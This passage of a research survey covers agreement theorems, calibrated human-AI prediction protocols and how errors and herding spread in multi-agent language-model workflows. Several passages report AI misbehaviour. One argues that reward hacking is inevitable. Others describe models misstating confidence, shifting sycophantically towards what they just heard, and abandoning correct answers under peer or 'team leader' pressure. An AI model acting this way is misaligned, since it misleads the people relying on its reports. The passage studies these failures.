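In 2018 Banerjee and colleagues interviewed 102 people in another Indian state about the same period. Eighty per cent said they had been confused, and 94 per cent said that others in their village had been too. Yet 85 per cent had held back from asking questions for fear of what people would think. They knew that their neighbours were confused, so this isn't pluralistic ignorance. They expected those neighbours to judge them anyway, and 80 per cent said that someone who asked so late would seem unintelligent.

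*Signaling, Shame, and Silence in Social Learning* (Chandrasekhar, Golub and Yang, 2018) separates two reasons for such silence. A person may avoid asking because the question would reveal low ability (signalling), or because she feels inhibited even in front of someone who already knows her ability (shame). In the experiment, a "seeker" could get information about a task from an "adviser". When the need for information was linked to cognitive ability, low-ability seekers became 55 per cent less likely to ask, although the information was worth a good deal of money to them.

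Signalling was the stronger force overall, especially between people who weren't close. Shame mattered most between people who were close in the social network or belonged to the same caste. People may therefore still be inhibited when talking to close friends, even though friends have less to find out about each other.

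## From 2005: how much talk agreement takes and whether the agreed answer is right

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that two rational agents who keep announcing their probabilities will eventually agree, but their proof lets the agents talk for as long as there are states to rule out. If each agent knows the answers to a few hundred yes-or-no questions, there are more possible states than atoms in the observable universe, so the proof allows for a conversation far longer than people could have. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), Aaronson asked whether honest, rational people still disagree because reaching agreement would take too long. He proved that this doesn't explain their disagreement, though he had expected that it would.

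### Why the conversation can be short

Two agents with a common prior take turns announcing their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the chance of an event. Aaronson proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, their estimates come within ε of each other after at most a constant times 1/(δε²) messages. This bound does not depend on how much the agents know.

The proof works because each reply takes account of the previous announcement. Suppose Ann announces *a* and Ben replies *b*. His reply is the best estimate he can make from what he knows, which now includes *a*. His remaining error can't be correlated with *a* or *b*, because he could use any such correlation to improve his estimate. It follows that, on average over the prior,

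squared error of *a* = squared error of *b* + (*a* − *b*)²

So each reply reduces the expected squared error by the average squared gap between the two announcements. Let ε and δ both be 0.1. As long as successive announcements differ by at least 0.1 with a probability of at least 0.1, the average squared gap is at least 0.1 × 0.1², or 0.001. Ann's first error averages at most 0.25, because she could do that well by always saying 1/2. The agents can therefore disagree this much for at most 250 messages. (Aaronson's own proof tracks the variance of the estimates, which rises by as much as the error falls.)

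Longer disagreements are possible but rare. By the same arithmetic, the prior probability that one agent says 1/4 and the other says 3/4 for a thousand messages is at most about 0.001.

The order of the bound stays the same even if each message is only two bits long. For *N* agents in a network where information can travel from any agent to any other, the bound becomes *Nd*²/(δε²), where *d* is the largest number of steps between any two agents. Agreement takes little communication because the agents only have to agree with each other. If two agents had to calculate an arbitrary function of their combined information to within 0.1, they would usually need to exchange about as many bits as their data contain.

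Aaronson points out that rational disagreements would look strange. Suppose Ben gives useful quantum computers a 5 per cent chance of arriving by 2050, and Ann replies that she gives them 90 per cent. She should expect his next estimate to be 90 per cent on average, because he will have taken her information into account and added his own. Neither can predict in which direction the other will disagree next, so the exchange would not look like haggling, in which two people gradually concede points to each other. In his 2015 talk, Aaronson says mathematicians arguing at a blackboard come close to the rational pattern, since they have often swapped positions five minutes later.

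### What still makes agreement expensive

Even a short conversation may require a lot of computation, because a rational agent has to update probabilities over every possible state. Aaronson's agents avoid this by sampling random states that fit what they know. Sampling gives slightly wrong estimates, and a small error can change a message if the exact value lies on the boundary between two messages. The agents therefore add random noise to their messages, which hides the errors. An observer who saw the agents' knowledge and the transcript could hardly tell them from perfectly rational agents, even with unlimited computing power.

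The number of samples doesn't depend on how much the agents know, but it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is a billion when ε and δ are both 0.1. Aaronson concedes that the procedure isn't practical. When rational agents exchange opinions across a network, even approximating one agent's posterior can be PSPACE-hard, so there is almost certainly no fast general method.

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), by Aran Nayebi, treats the alignment of AI systems with people as an agreement problem. *N* agents, some human and some artificial, must come within ε of each other on each of *M* tasks, with probability at least 1 − δ. Nayebi proves lower bounds on the communication this takes, and these bounds grow with the number of tasks and agents. More computing power or better reasoning can't remove the need for this communication.

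The number of possible states is a further barrier for agents who learn from samples. A sample of 1,000 cases has about a 90 per cent chance of missing a situation that comes up once in 10,000. Nayebi concludes that with many states and limited samples, there will inevitably be some reward hacking, where an AI system scores well on its measured goal but fails at the intended one. He recommends that people overseeing AI systems concentrate on safety-critical situations instead of covering everything evenly. Lower bounds of this kind concern the hardest cases, so they don't show how much communication a particular system needs.

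### When agreement is accurate

Aaronson deliberately ignored whether the agreed estimate is right, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists that question among those his result leaves open. When two agents each toss a fair coin and estimate the probability that the coins match, they agree on 1/2 immediately, although their two results together would give the answer.

*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) shows that the answer agents agree on is accurate when their signals are substitutes, meaning that a signal improves an estimate less when the agent already has the other one. The signals in Aumann's example of a coin with unknown bias are substitutes. In the matching coins example, a signal improves the estimate more when the agent already has the other one.

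| What the agents estimate | Average squared error with no evidence | With one agent's toss | With both tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bias of Aumann's coin | 0.083 | 0.056 | 0.042 |
| Whether two fair coins match | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

To see why diminishing returns help, suppose Ann and Ben have talked until their estimates are equal and common knowledge. An eavesdropper who had heard only the conversation would have the same estimate, so Ann's private evidence adds nothing to what she and Ben have said. If returns diminish at every stage of the conversation, her evidence can't add anything for Ben either, since he knows more than the eavesdropper. His estimate is therefore already the one their pooled information supports. Frongillo and colleagues prove an approximate version, in which agents who are close to agreement are also close to that estimate. The argument fails for the matching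 coins because learning Ann's coin wouldn't help the eavesdropper but would give Ben the answer.

In 2012 the economist Michael Ostrovsky found a condition on the question being asked instead of on the evidence. He studied markets in which a few strategic traders, each with some private information, trade a security that will pay an uncertain amount. A security is separable if the traders can never get stuck like the two coin-tossers. This means there is no prior under which every trader expects the same payment whatever she has observed, while the actual payment is still uncertain. Ostrovsky proved that, in every equilibrium, the price of a separable security approaches its expected value given the traders' pooled information. For any other security, there is some prior and some equilibrium in which the price does not approach that value.

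Suppose two traders each see one of two coins and know that both coins are fair. If a security pays a dollar when the coins match, the traders get stuck at a price of 50 cents, so the security isn't separable. A security that pays a dollar for each head is separable. If each trader expected the same payment whatever her own coin showed, the payment would be uncorrelated with each coin, and therefore with the total number of heads. But the payment is the number of heads, so it would be uncorrelated with itself, which is possible only if it is constant. Researchers have since run prediction markets with AI agents.

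### Calibration in place of rationality

A doctor and a computer model don't share a prior over all possible states of the world. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the assumptions of a common prior and perfect reasoning with a condition the parties can check from their records. Each day a doctor and a model discuss a new patient. They take turns stating the probability of, say, a heart attack until their estimates are within ε of each other, and later they learn what happened.

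The condition is a form of calibration. Stated probabilities are calibrated if they match frequencies, so that about 70 per cent of the claims given a probability of 70 per cent are true. Conversation calibration requires this to hold separately for each thing the other party might have just said. For example, among patients for whom the doctor said 30 per cent and the model replied 60 per cent, about 60 per cent must have had a heart attack.

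On those days, the average squared error is 0.33 for the doctor's 0.3 and 0.24 for the model's 0.6. The difference, 0.09, is the square of the gap between the two predictions. Aaronson's proof has the same relation, but here it comes from the records and needs no prior. Collina and colleagues use it to show that, over a long enough series, the parties agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of days. The parties' final predictions are also more accurate than either party's first ones.

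The condition involves only the last two statements, so an algorithm can learn from past cases how to correct any existing model's replies. Rational agents with a correct prior satisfy the condition automatically. In another version, the doctor names the treatment she thinks best instead of stating probabilities. Within 1/(εδ) rounds, the parties reach agreement, meaning that each thinks the other's recommendation is at most ε worse than their own.

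Calibration alone doesn't make anyone use their evidence. If the doctor and the model both quote the average rate of heart attacks for every patient, they are calibrated and agree at once. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) therefore also requires each party to make good use of its own data. Across the days when Ann says 0.6 after Ben has said 0.3, her 0.6 must predict at least as well as any formula of a chosen type that uses only her data.

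They prove that the final predictions are then about as accurate as the best formula of a chosen type that uses both parties' data. This requires a link between that type and the type of formula that uses only one party's data. Whenever a formula using both sets of data beats a constant guess, some formula using only Ann's or only Ben's data must also beat that guess, at least slightly. Linear formulas always meet this requirement, for the same reason that the security paying a dollar per head is separable. If the remaining error is uncorrelated with each piece of Ann's data and each piece of Ben's, it is uncorrelated with any weighted sum of them.

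The result for linear formulas holds for any data, whereas the argument from substitutes needs a particular kind of evidence. But the result guarantees only a match with the best linear formula, which may be poor. For the matching coins, the best linear formula is to say 1/2 every time, so the coin-tossers meet the guarantee without learning anything.

### When each agent speaks only once

A doctor and a model can respond to each other, but in many organisations and AI systems each agent passes its conclusion forward and gets no response. *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (Kearns, Roth and Ryu, 2025) studies networks of this kind. Each agent sees some of the data and the predictions of the agents just before it, fits the best linear formula it can, and passes on only its own prediction.

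The order of the agents can matter even in very simple cases. Suppose Ben has read a faulty thermometer and Ann knows its error. If Ann goes first, she has nothing useful to pass on, because she can't infer anything about the temperature from the error. Ben then has only his reading, and if the temperature and the error vary equally, he can remove only half of the uncertainty about the temperature. But if Ben passes his prediction to someone who knows the error, that person can work out the exact temperature.

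It doesn't help if Ann and Ben both report to a manager with no data of her own, since she gets Ben's prediction and nothing from Ann. Kearns and colleagues find that accuracy depends on the network's depth, the number of agents on the longest path through it. For any depth *D*, they construct data with *D* + 1 features (separate pieces of data about each case) that together predict the outcome perfectly. If each agent sees one feature and the network is no deeper than *D*, no agent's average squared error falls below 1/(*D* + 1), however many agents there are.

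The last agent on a long path can predict almost as well as the best linear formula using all the features, if the agents on the path see the features often enough. Kearns and colleagues prove that if every *M* consecutive agents on a path together see all the features, the last agent's error exceeds that formula's by at most order *M*/√*D*.

As in Aaronson's proof, each agent's error is lower than the previous agent's by the average squared gap between their predictions. The error can only fall so far, so a long path must contain a stretch of *M* agents whose predictions barely change. Each of these agents has made the best use of what it sees, and they nearly agree, so their predictions must be close to the best one for all the features together.

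*Optimal Rates for Agentic Networked Information Aggregation* (Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, September 2026) improved the bound to order *M*²/*D* and proved that no better general bound exists. The improvement comes from applying the earlier argument to the second half of the path, where the error is already small and has less room to fall. In the worst case, the error stays above a fixed level until the path is about *M*² agents long, which is about a hundred agents if it takes ten to cover all the features. Beyond that length, doubling the path halves the bound.

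The fixed level in their proof is only about 0.00008 for an outcome with a variance of at least 1, so the result shows how the worst error changes with depth, but not that it is large. The worst cases also have to be designed for a particular depth. Bateni and colleagues show that for any fixed set of features and outcomes, the excess error eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor every *M* agents, which is much faster than in the worst cases. In experiments on two real datasets, Kearns and colleagues found that predictions quickly approached the best formula as depth increased. Predictions with more agents feeding into them also tended to perform better, although the theory doesn't guarantee this.

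### Exchanging probabilities or decisions

AI agents that work together often tell each other only what they think should be done next. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, compare this with exchanging probabilities. In their example, three hidden signs, *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃, are each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Ann sees *b*₁ and *b*₃, and Ben sees *b*₂. They have to answer a yes-or-no question, and the chance that "yes" is right is

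*p* = 0.5 + 0.20 *b*₁ + 0.15 *b*₁*b*₂ + 0.10 *b*₁*b*₂*b*₃

Ann can't use *b*₃ at first, because its effect depends on *b*₂. Suppose *b*₁ is +1. She speaks first, Ben replies, and she gives the final answer.

| *b*₂ and *b*₃ | Ann's first probability | Ben's reply | Ann's final probability | Best answer | Answer if they exchange only "yes" or "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 | yes | yes |
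| +1, −1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.75 | yes | yes |
| −1, +1 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 | no | yes |
| −1, −1 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.65 | yes | yes |

When they exchange probabilities, Ben's reply reveals *b*₂, and Ann's final probability is the one all three signs support. If they exchange only answers, however, Ben says "yes" whether his probability is 0.85 or 0.55. Ann learns nothing about *b*₂, so she can't use *b*₃ and repeats her first answer. A farmer in a cascade hides her evidence in the same way when she plants the new seed whatever her trial showed. Further rounds don't help, and Ann and Ben give the wrong answer in one of the four cases. If *b*₁ is −1, the same happens with "yes" and "no" swapped.

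The agreed answer is wrong a quarter of the time in the sense that it differs from the best answer given all three signs. In the third row, that best answer is right only 55 per cent of the time. Overall, exchanging probabilities raises the chance of a correct answer from 70 to 72.5 per cent, so the loss in this example is small.

The advantage depends on agents reporting their confidence honestly. Language models tend to misstate their confidence, and they can be sycophantic, shifting their reports towards what they have just heard. Suppose Ben hears that Ann favours "yes", and so says 0.725 when he should say 0.55, and 0.875 when he should say 0.85. If Ann expects an honest report of either 0.55 or 0.85 and picks the nearer, she reads both of his reports as 0.85. In the third row, she ends up at 0.95 instead of 0.45.

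Records of earlier conversations can correct this. In those records, "yes" was right in 55 per cent of the cases where Ben said 0.725 after Ann said 0.70, so Ann can replace his number with 0.55. Shi and colleagues prove that such recalibration recovers the full answer as long as different honest probabilities still lead to different reports. If Ben repeated Ann's 0.70 whatever he believed, she could recover nothing from his report.

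### Language models in a maze

Shi and colleagues then gave pairs of agents a maze on a six-by-six grid. One agent saw half of the squares and the other saw the rest. They exchanged four rounds of messages before every move, and one wrong move ended the attempt. Small neural networks trained for the task did better when they exchanged probabilities than when they exchanged moves, and they improved with each round. When the researchers distorted the probabilities, performance collapsed, but recalibration that took account of the partner's last message restored nearly all of it.

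They also tested four ready-made language models, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, on 30 mazes with ten attempts at each. Asking the models to state probabilities instead of exchanging moves slightly improved the results of GPT-4.1-mini and left the other three about the same or worse. The researchers then used 100 other mazes to learn how to correct the stated probabilities. With this correction, the average success rate after four rounds at least doubled for every model.

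Part of this gain had little to do with combining evidence. The mazes ran from the top left corner to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97 per cent of the time. The researchers tried a crude rule that replaced any prediction of up or left with even odds on down and right. For GPT-5.4-nano, this worked about as well as recalibration. For GPT-5, recalibration did slightly better after several rounds. Even with recalibration, the language models solved far fewer mazes than the small networks trained for the task.

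Sending more information didn't solve the problem either. When GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano passed on their full responses instead of only probabilities, they solved almost none of the mazes. Yet GPT-5.4-nano, working alone, solved more than 85 per cent of them when it could see the whole map.

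## From 2023: how errors pass along workflows of AI agents

The language models in the maze had to cooperate because neither could see the whole map. Developers also split tasks between models to make the work easier or to have one model check another. One agent might collect facts, a second write an answer and a third check it for mistakes. A workflow is the fixed order in which such agents pass outputs to one another. An agent usually can't tell how reliable its input is, so one agent's mistake can end up in the work of all the others.

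### The hope that debate would correct mistakes

In 2023 Yilun Du and colleagues proposed letting copies of a language model debate. Each copy answers a question, reads and criticises the others' answers and reasoning, then revises its own answer. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial products such as Amazon Bedrock now rely on the same premise that several agents can catch errors a single agent would miss.

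This works best if the copies make different mistakes. The farmers who compared results did better than each would have done alone because their trials were independent. But if three copies of a model all get the same questions wrong, their majority answer is wrong as often as any single copy's. Debate can then help only if a copy notices a flaw in an argument that it would have made itself.

According to Pitre and colleagues, Wynn and colleagues found in 2025 that debate can also lower accuracy, because agents abandon correct answers after reading what the others wrote. Cemri, Pan and colleagues reported in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) that teams of agents often did hardly better than single agents on popular benchmarks.

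To find out why, Cemri and colleagues studied 150 traces, which are records of what the agents wrote while working on a task. They identified 14 kinds of failure, then used a language model to look for these in more than 1,600 traces. They group the failures into poor system design, misalignment between agents and inadequate checking of results. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches these groups to three places where a check could go: the instructions each agent gets, the handovers between agents and the criteria for accepting the finished work.

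*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a sequence of agents that ended with a confident probability, although the later agents had never checked whether the earlier agents' evidence had any substance. In another case, agents criticised each other's views until a correct minority view disappeared.

To find what distinguishes debates that fail, Pitre and colleagues ran 7,300 tasks with open models of up to 120 billion parameters. They compared the 3,211 debates that went beyond one round and reached a wrong answer with 500 debates that reached a correct one, using annotations made without knowledge of the outcome.

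| What happened in the debate | Debates that ended correctly | Debates that ended wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reasoned badly | 35% | 35% |
| An agent misused a tool or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| The agents agreed too early | 20% | 71% |
| A wrong way of framing the question persisted | 8% | 60% |
| The agents failed to recover from an error | 37% | 94% |

Bad reasoning was equally common in both groups, and 91 per cent of the successful debates contained some error. The groups differed in whether the agents corrected their errors. The result in the last row partly follows from how the researchers chose the debates, since agents who make an error and still end up wrong have usually failed to recover from it. The early agreement is more informative, and errors of this kind became more frequent in the second round, when agents first saw each other's answers.

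Pitre and colleagues also compared different set-ups on the same questions. Letting agents look up documents cut the failure rate from 75 to 36 per cent on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Increasing the team from three agents to seven had no significant effect. Bad reasoning was less common in larger teams, but they more often suppressed correct answers held by a minority of agents.

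### What can happen at a handover

Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish three ways in which an error can arise or disappear between agents:

- The sender is wrong, and the receiver passes the error on.
- The sender is wrong, and the receiver corrects the error.
- The sender is right, and the receiver replaces the correct answer with a wrong one.

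Wynn and colleagues observed that an agent in a debate can also start with the right answer and give it up after reading a wrong message.

Suppose a sender is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and the receiver corrects 40 per cent of the wrong answers but overturns 10 per cent of the right ones. The receiver is then wrong in 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2 of cases, as often as the sender. The handover changes the result in 16 per cent of cases, half for the better and half for the worse, but a comparison of overall accuracy would not show this.

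If every later agent behaves like this receiver, the error rate also stays at 20 per cent in a longer chain. If the first agent is wrong half the time, the error rate falls to 35 per cent after one handover and 27.5 per cent after two, but never below 20 per cent. If the first agent is wrong only 5 per cent of the time, the error rate rises to 12.5 per cent after one handover. If each agent corrects a share *c* of wrong answers and overturns a share *o* of right ones, the error rate approaches *o*/(*o* + *c*), whatever the first agent's error rate.

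It is hard to work out from a trace which agent caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) collected annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems and found that automated methods performed poorly at identifying the cause. In one test reported in *Who Broke the System?* (2026), a newer method identified the right agent 52 to 69 per cent of the time, but the right step only 23 to 38 per cent.

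### Following a planted error

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) avoid this difficulty by planting the errors themselves. Their model, REPA, uses measurements of the individual agents to predict how much a planted error will change a workflow's final answer.

The researchers run a workflow twice on the same question and change only one thing in the second run, such as a date in a text that an agent reads. Another language model compares the two runs at each agent and scores how much the agent's input and output have changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. It gives separate scores for factual errors, made-up claims, unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevance to the task. The answer in the first run doesn't have to be correct, because the scores measure how far the planted error spreads.

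Yu and colleagues then estimate two matrices for each agent. Let *f* list the changes in everything the agent receives, whether from the planted error or from other agents. The matrix *A* converts these into a change in the agent's overall input, and the matrix *M* converts that into a change in its output. The predicted change in the output is *MAf*. They need matrices because one kind of error can turn into another, for example when an agent makes up an explanation for a wrong date. They choose the entries that best fit the measured changes, allowing no negative entries and penalising large ones.

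With only one kind of error, each matrix is a single number. Suppose a researcher agent reads a document and sends notes to a writer agent, which answers the question. An error planted in the document changes the researcher's input by 0.5.

| Stage | Multiply the previous change by | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's input | – | 0.50 |
| Researcher's output | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Writer's input | 0.75 | 0.30 |
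| Writer's output | 0.5 | 0.15 |

Thirty per cent of the planted change reaches the final answer, since 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.3.

The workflow might also include a checker that reads the researcher's notes and sends comments to the writer. The checker's input changes by the full 0.4, and its output by half as much, 0.2. If half of that output change, 0.1, reaches the writer's input and the notes still contribute 0.3, the writer's input changes by 0.4 and its output by 0.2. REPA adds up the contributions of all the paths in this way. When agents send work back for revision, REPA treats each round as a separate stage, so the number of paths stays finite.

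The checker halved the error it received, but the final answer still changed more than before because the error reached the writer twice. The final change can be smaller if the writer relies less on the notes once it also has comments. For example, if only a quarter of the change in the notes affected the writer's input, the final change would be (0.1 + 0.1) × 0.5 = 0.1, less than without the checker. Yu and colleagues therefore fit the numbers separately for each workflow.

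REPA allows no negative entries, so it can't fully represent a useful warning. If the checker writes "this date is wrong", its output differs greatly from what it writes in the run without the error. REPA can predict that this difference will have little effect on the writer, but not that it will cancel the error in the notes.

### How well the predictions work

Yu and colleagues tested three of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 9, 14 and 122 billion parameters, in six workflows:

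- a sequence
- parallel answers followed by a vote
- a debate
- a hierarchy
- a limited number of feedback rounds
- a mesh

The main tests used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Their own benchmark, ErrPropBench-10, covers seven subjects, such as DNA and the Roman Empire, and three sets of multi-step reasoning questions. Each of these ten settings has 100 questions for fitting, 20 for validation and 30 for testing.

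They compared REPA with direct regression, which uses a single step to predict the change in the final answer from the initial change. They tested how well each method ranked conditions by how strongly an error affected the final answer. Averaged across the three models, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.84 for REPA and 0.47 for direct regression, where 1 means a perfect ranking.

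REPA has an advantage in this comparison because it accounts for where the error entered the workflow. Direct regression uses one formula for errors planted in different places, so a fairer comparison would use a separate regression formula for each place. The scores may also be biased because the model that compared the runs was given information about the planted error, although it was instructed not to use that information as evidence.

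REPA is much better at ranking effects than at predicting their size. Its average error was between 0.22 and 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly better than direct regression's 0.25 to 0.26. Across the benchmark's ten settings, its rank correlation averaged 0.81 but ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. For questions about photosynthesis, the correlation was 0.82, although the predicted sizes were off by 0.39 on average.

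The damage from an error depended mostly on how many agents read it. Errors planted in a single agent's input lowered the average accuracy of the six workflows by about 2 to 4 percentage points, while errors in a text the agents shared lowered it by 16 to 27 points. Errors that reach only one agent can cancel out, or other agents can contradict them. But when a shared text is corrupted, as with a mistaken public forecast, no agent has a clean copy.

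The effect of errors also depended on the workflow. With the 14-billion-parameter model, errors planted in the shared text cut accuracy from 38 to 8 per cent in the mesh, but only from 34 to 28 per cent in the workflow with feedback. The largest model was the most accurate without planted errors, but its accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 percentage points when the shared text was wrong.

REPA can also trace a failure back to its source. It takes each agent's decline, subtracts the part that earlier agents' declines would explain, and picks the agent with the largest remainder. In a test where Yu and colleagues disabled one agent, this method identified it 77 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for picking the agent that had changed most. The disabled agent was easier to find than the cause of most real failures, because it wrote only a placeholder and the researchers had a healthy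 run for comparison.

They also used REPA to decide which agent should receive documents relevant to the question. Giving the documents to one well-chosen agent raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16 per cent more tokens (the units of text a model processes). Giving them to every agent used far more tokens and was clearly more accurate only for the 14-billion-parameter model.

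### Errors that agents make themselves

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) also follows errors from agent to agent, but finds that they shrink along the way. This study and those by Yu and colleagues and by Ganguly and colleagues differ from one another in what counts as an error and in what the agents have to work with.

| | Yu and colleagues | Jamshidi and colleagues | Ganguly and colleagues |
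|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the errors | Researchers plant them | Models make them in the main test | Models make them |
| What agents do | Play roles in six workflows | Revise an answer, seeing the question and all earlier answers | Play roles in three workflows of four agents |
| What researchers measure | The difference between two runs | How well claims match reference facts | Whether each agent's answer is right |
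| Purpose | To predict how far an error will spread | To describe how errors change | To estimate after a run which answers are wrong |

Jamshidi and colleagues ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B. They split each answer into separate claims and scored how poorly the facts supported them, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). In chains of three, the average score improved from 0.42 for the first agent to 0.27 for the last. But factual accuracy fell from 78.9 to 76.9 per cent, and the quality of the answers declined slightly at each handover.

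What happened to individual claims partly explains this. Later agents corrected 35 per cent of the claims, weakened another 19 per cent and made 7 per cent worse. They also deleted 11 per cent, and spoiled or needlessly removed a further 4 per cent that had been correct. An agent can lower the score for unsupported claims by saying less, but the answer may then leave out something true.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from revision. GPT-5.3's average score was the same as the first agents' average, and LLaMA's was the same as the third agents', so each model apparently always had the same place in the chain in the main test. The decline in scores could therefore partly reflect a more careful model at the end. Jamshidi and colleagues also tried all six orders of the models. Chains that ended with LLaMA had final scores of 0.26 and 0.27, and those that ended with GPT-5.3 had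 scores of 0.33 and 0.34. They report that later rewriting could make the answer worse when LLaMA went first.

A single agent that could look up documents scored 0.35 for unsupported claims, worse than the chain's 0.27, but it was more accurate, at 81.5 per cent. Even a single agent without documents, at 79.2 per cent, was more accurate than the chain. A chain may therefore suit a task where a false claim does more harm than a missing one.

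These results are compatible with those of Yu and colleagues. In Jamshidi and colleagues' main test, every agent saw the original question and could use its own knowledge to correct the previous answer. Yu and colleagues corrupted the shared text, which the agents would have needed to correct an error.

### Estimating risk from a trace

A developer deciding whether to trust an answer usually has only one trace and no successful run to compare it with. Ganguly and colleagues trained a model on traces with known right and wrong answers to estimate each agent's risk of error. The model needs the agent's answer, so it can't predict a failure before the agent responds, but developers could use it to choose which answers to check or which agents to run again.

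The model starts with signs of uncertainty in an agent's own answer, such as its stated confidence. It then uses the exchange between sender and receiver to estimate two effects on the receiver's risk, one if the sender was right and one if it was wrong. Since whether the sender was right is unknown, the model weights the two effects by its estimate of the sender's risk.

Suppose a receiver's own answer suggests a 27 per cent risk, which is −1 on the model's logarithmic scale. Suppose also that the receiver has rejected the sender's answer, and that this rejection adds 2 to the figure if the sender was right and subtracts 1 if it was wrong.

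| Estimated risk that the sender is wrong | Adjustment | Receiver's estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4 | 60% |
| 80% | 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4 | 20% |

When a receiver disagrees with a sender, this suggests that the receiver is wrong if the sender is reliable, and right if the sender is unreliable. An earlier method by Liu and colleagues could not represent this, because it assumed that a higher risk of error in the sender never lowers the risk in the receiver.

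Ganguly and colleagues tested their method on questions in mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, using small Qwen models with up to 4 billion parameters. They scored it by how often it rated a wrong final answer as riskier than a right one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The score was about 5 percentage points higher on average when the method read the exchange than when it read only the receiver's text. In sequential workflows, carrying risk estimates along the whole chain raised the score from 63 to 66 per cent. At that level, the method could help decide which answers to check first, but it is not accurate enough to show which answers can be trusted.

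The improvement also doesn't show that the model's two effects represent what they are supposed to. In the hierarchical workflow, its predictions improved when the researchers swapped the labels for right and wrong senders. Extra training made the two effects match the labels but hardly changed the accuracy of the predictions. To find out whether a wrong message caused an agent's error, researchers would have to change the message and run the agent again, as Yu and colleagues do.

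## From 2025: herding among AI agents

In a workflow, agents pass on errors in the text they send to each other. Agents may also mislead each other when they see only what the others chose, like the farmers in a cascade. In the Music Lab, people's choices gradually drifted back towards the songs they preferred when choosing alone. Whether AI agents recover in the same way depends on how readily each one gives up its own answer, and on how its choice affects later choices once the next agent can see it.

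### How easily peers sway a single agent

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested four small open models on 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered alone, then answered again after reading one-line answers, without reasons, from six invented peers. In one condition, all six peers gave the right answer, and in another, all six gave the same wrong answer. In the third, mixed condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

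| Model | Right answers given up, mixed peers | Right answers given up, all peers wrong | Wrong answers corrected, mixed peers | Wrong answers corrected, all peers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

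Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. Models gave up right answers 47 percentage points more often when their peers were unanimously wrong than when their peers were mixed. Unanimously right peers increased corrections by only 19 points.

This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the mixed peers already favour the right answer by three votes to one. Making the peers unanimously right adds three votes to that answer, whereas making them unanimously wrong removes all its support. Qwen almost always followed unanimous peers, whether they were right or wrong, so its large gap comes entirely from the mixed condition. The other three models gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones, even when all the peers agreed. But the questions they first got wrong were probably harder, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge.

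Another of their results avoids both problems. Models that started with a wrong answer switched to their peers' unanimous answer 52 per cent of the time when it was right and 57 per cent of the time when it was also wrong. The models apparently responded to the agreement itself, whether or not the answer was correct.

Models also followed peers more when those peers had titles such as "team leader", again whether the peers were right or wrong. When all their peers gave the same wrong answer, models abandoned 64 per cent of their own right answers. Asking them to reason step by step reduced this to 37 per cent, but they then corrected fewer of their own mistakes. Asking them to reconsider at the end had a similar effect on both.

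An agent is sometimes right to give way. If six independent colleagues who are usually right all agree, a rational agent should normally follow them, and the models had no information showing that these peers were wrong as often as right. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) uses a medical task with the same odds as Anderson and Holt's urns, so one can calculate how much an agent should copy its colleagues. An AI clinician sees a symptom instead of a ball, along with the diagnoses of up to three colleagues.

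Scripted peers may also make models look more conformist than they are. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) criticises an earlier herding experiment that gave a single agent a fixed summary of other agents' choices. The set-up resembled classic psychology experiments so closely that advanced models recognised its purpose. When agents had to infer each other's opinions from a round-table discussion, herding shrank considerably and sometimes disappeared.

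### The Music Lab with AI agents

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) drew the social information from the agents' own choices. They rebuilt the Music Lab for 13 language models, using 48 songs newly produced by an AI music generator so that no model could have learned the songs' popularity during training.

Each agent had an age, a gender, a country and two favourite kinds of music. It saw all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and recommended as many of the four as it liked. The researchers ran 17 separate worlds for each model:

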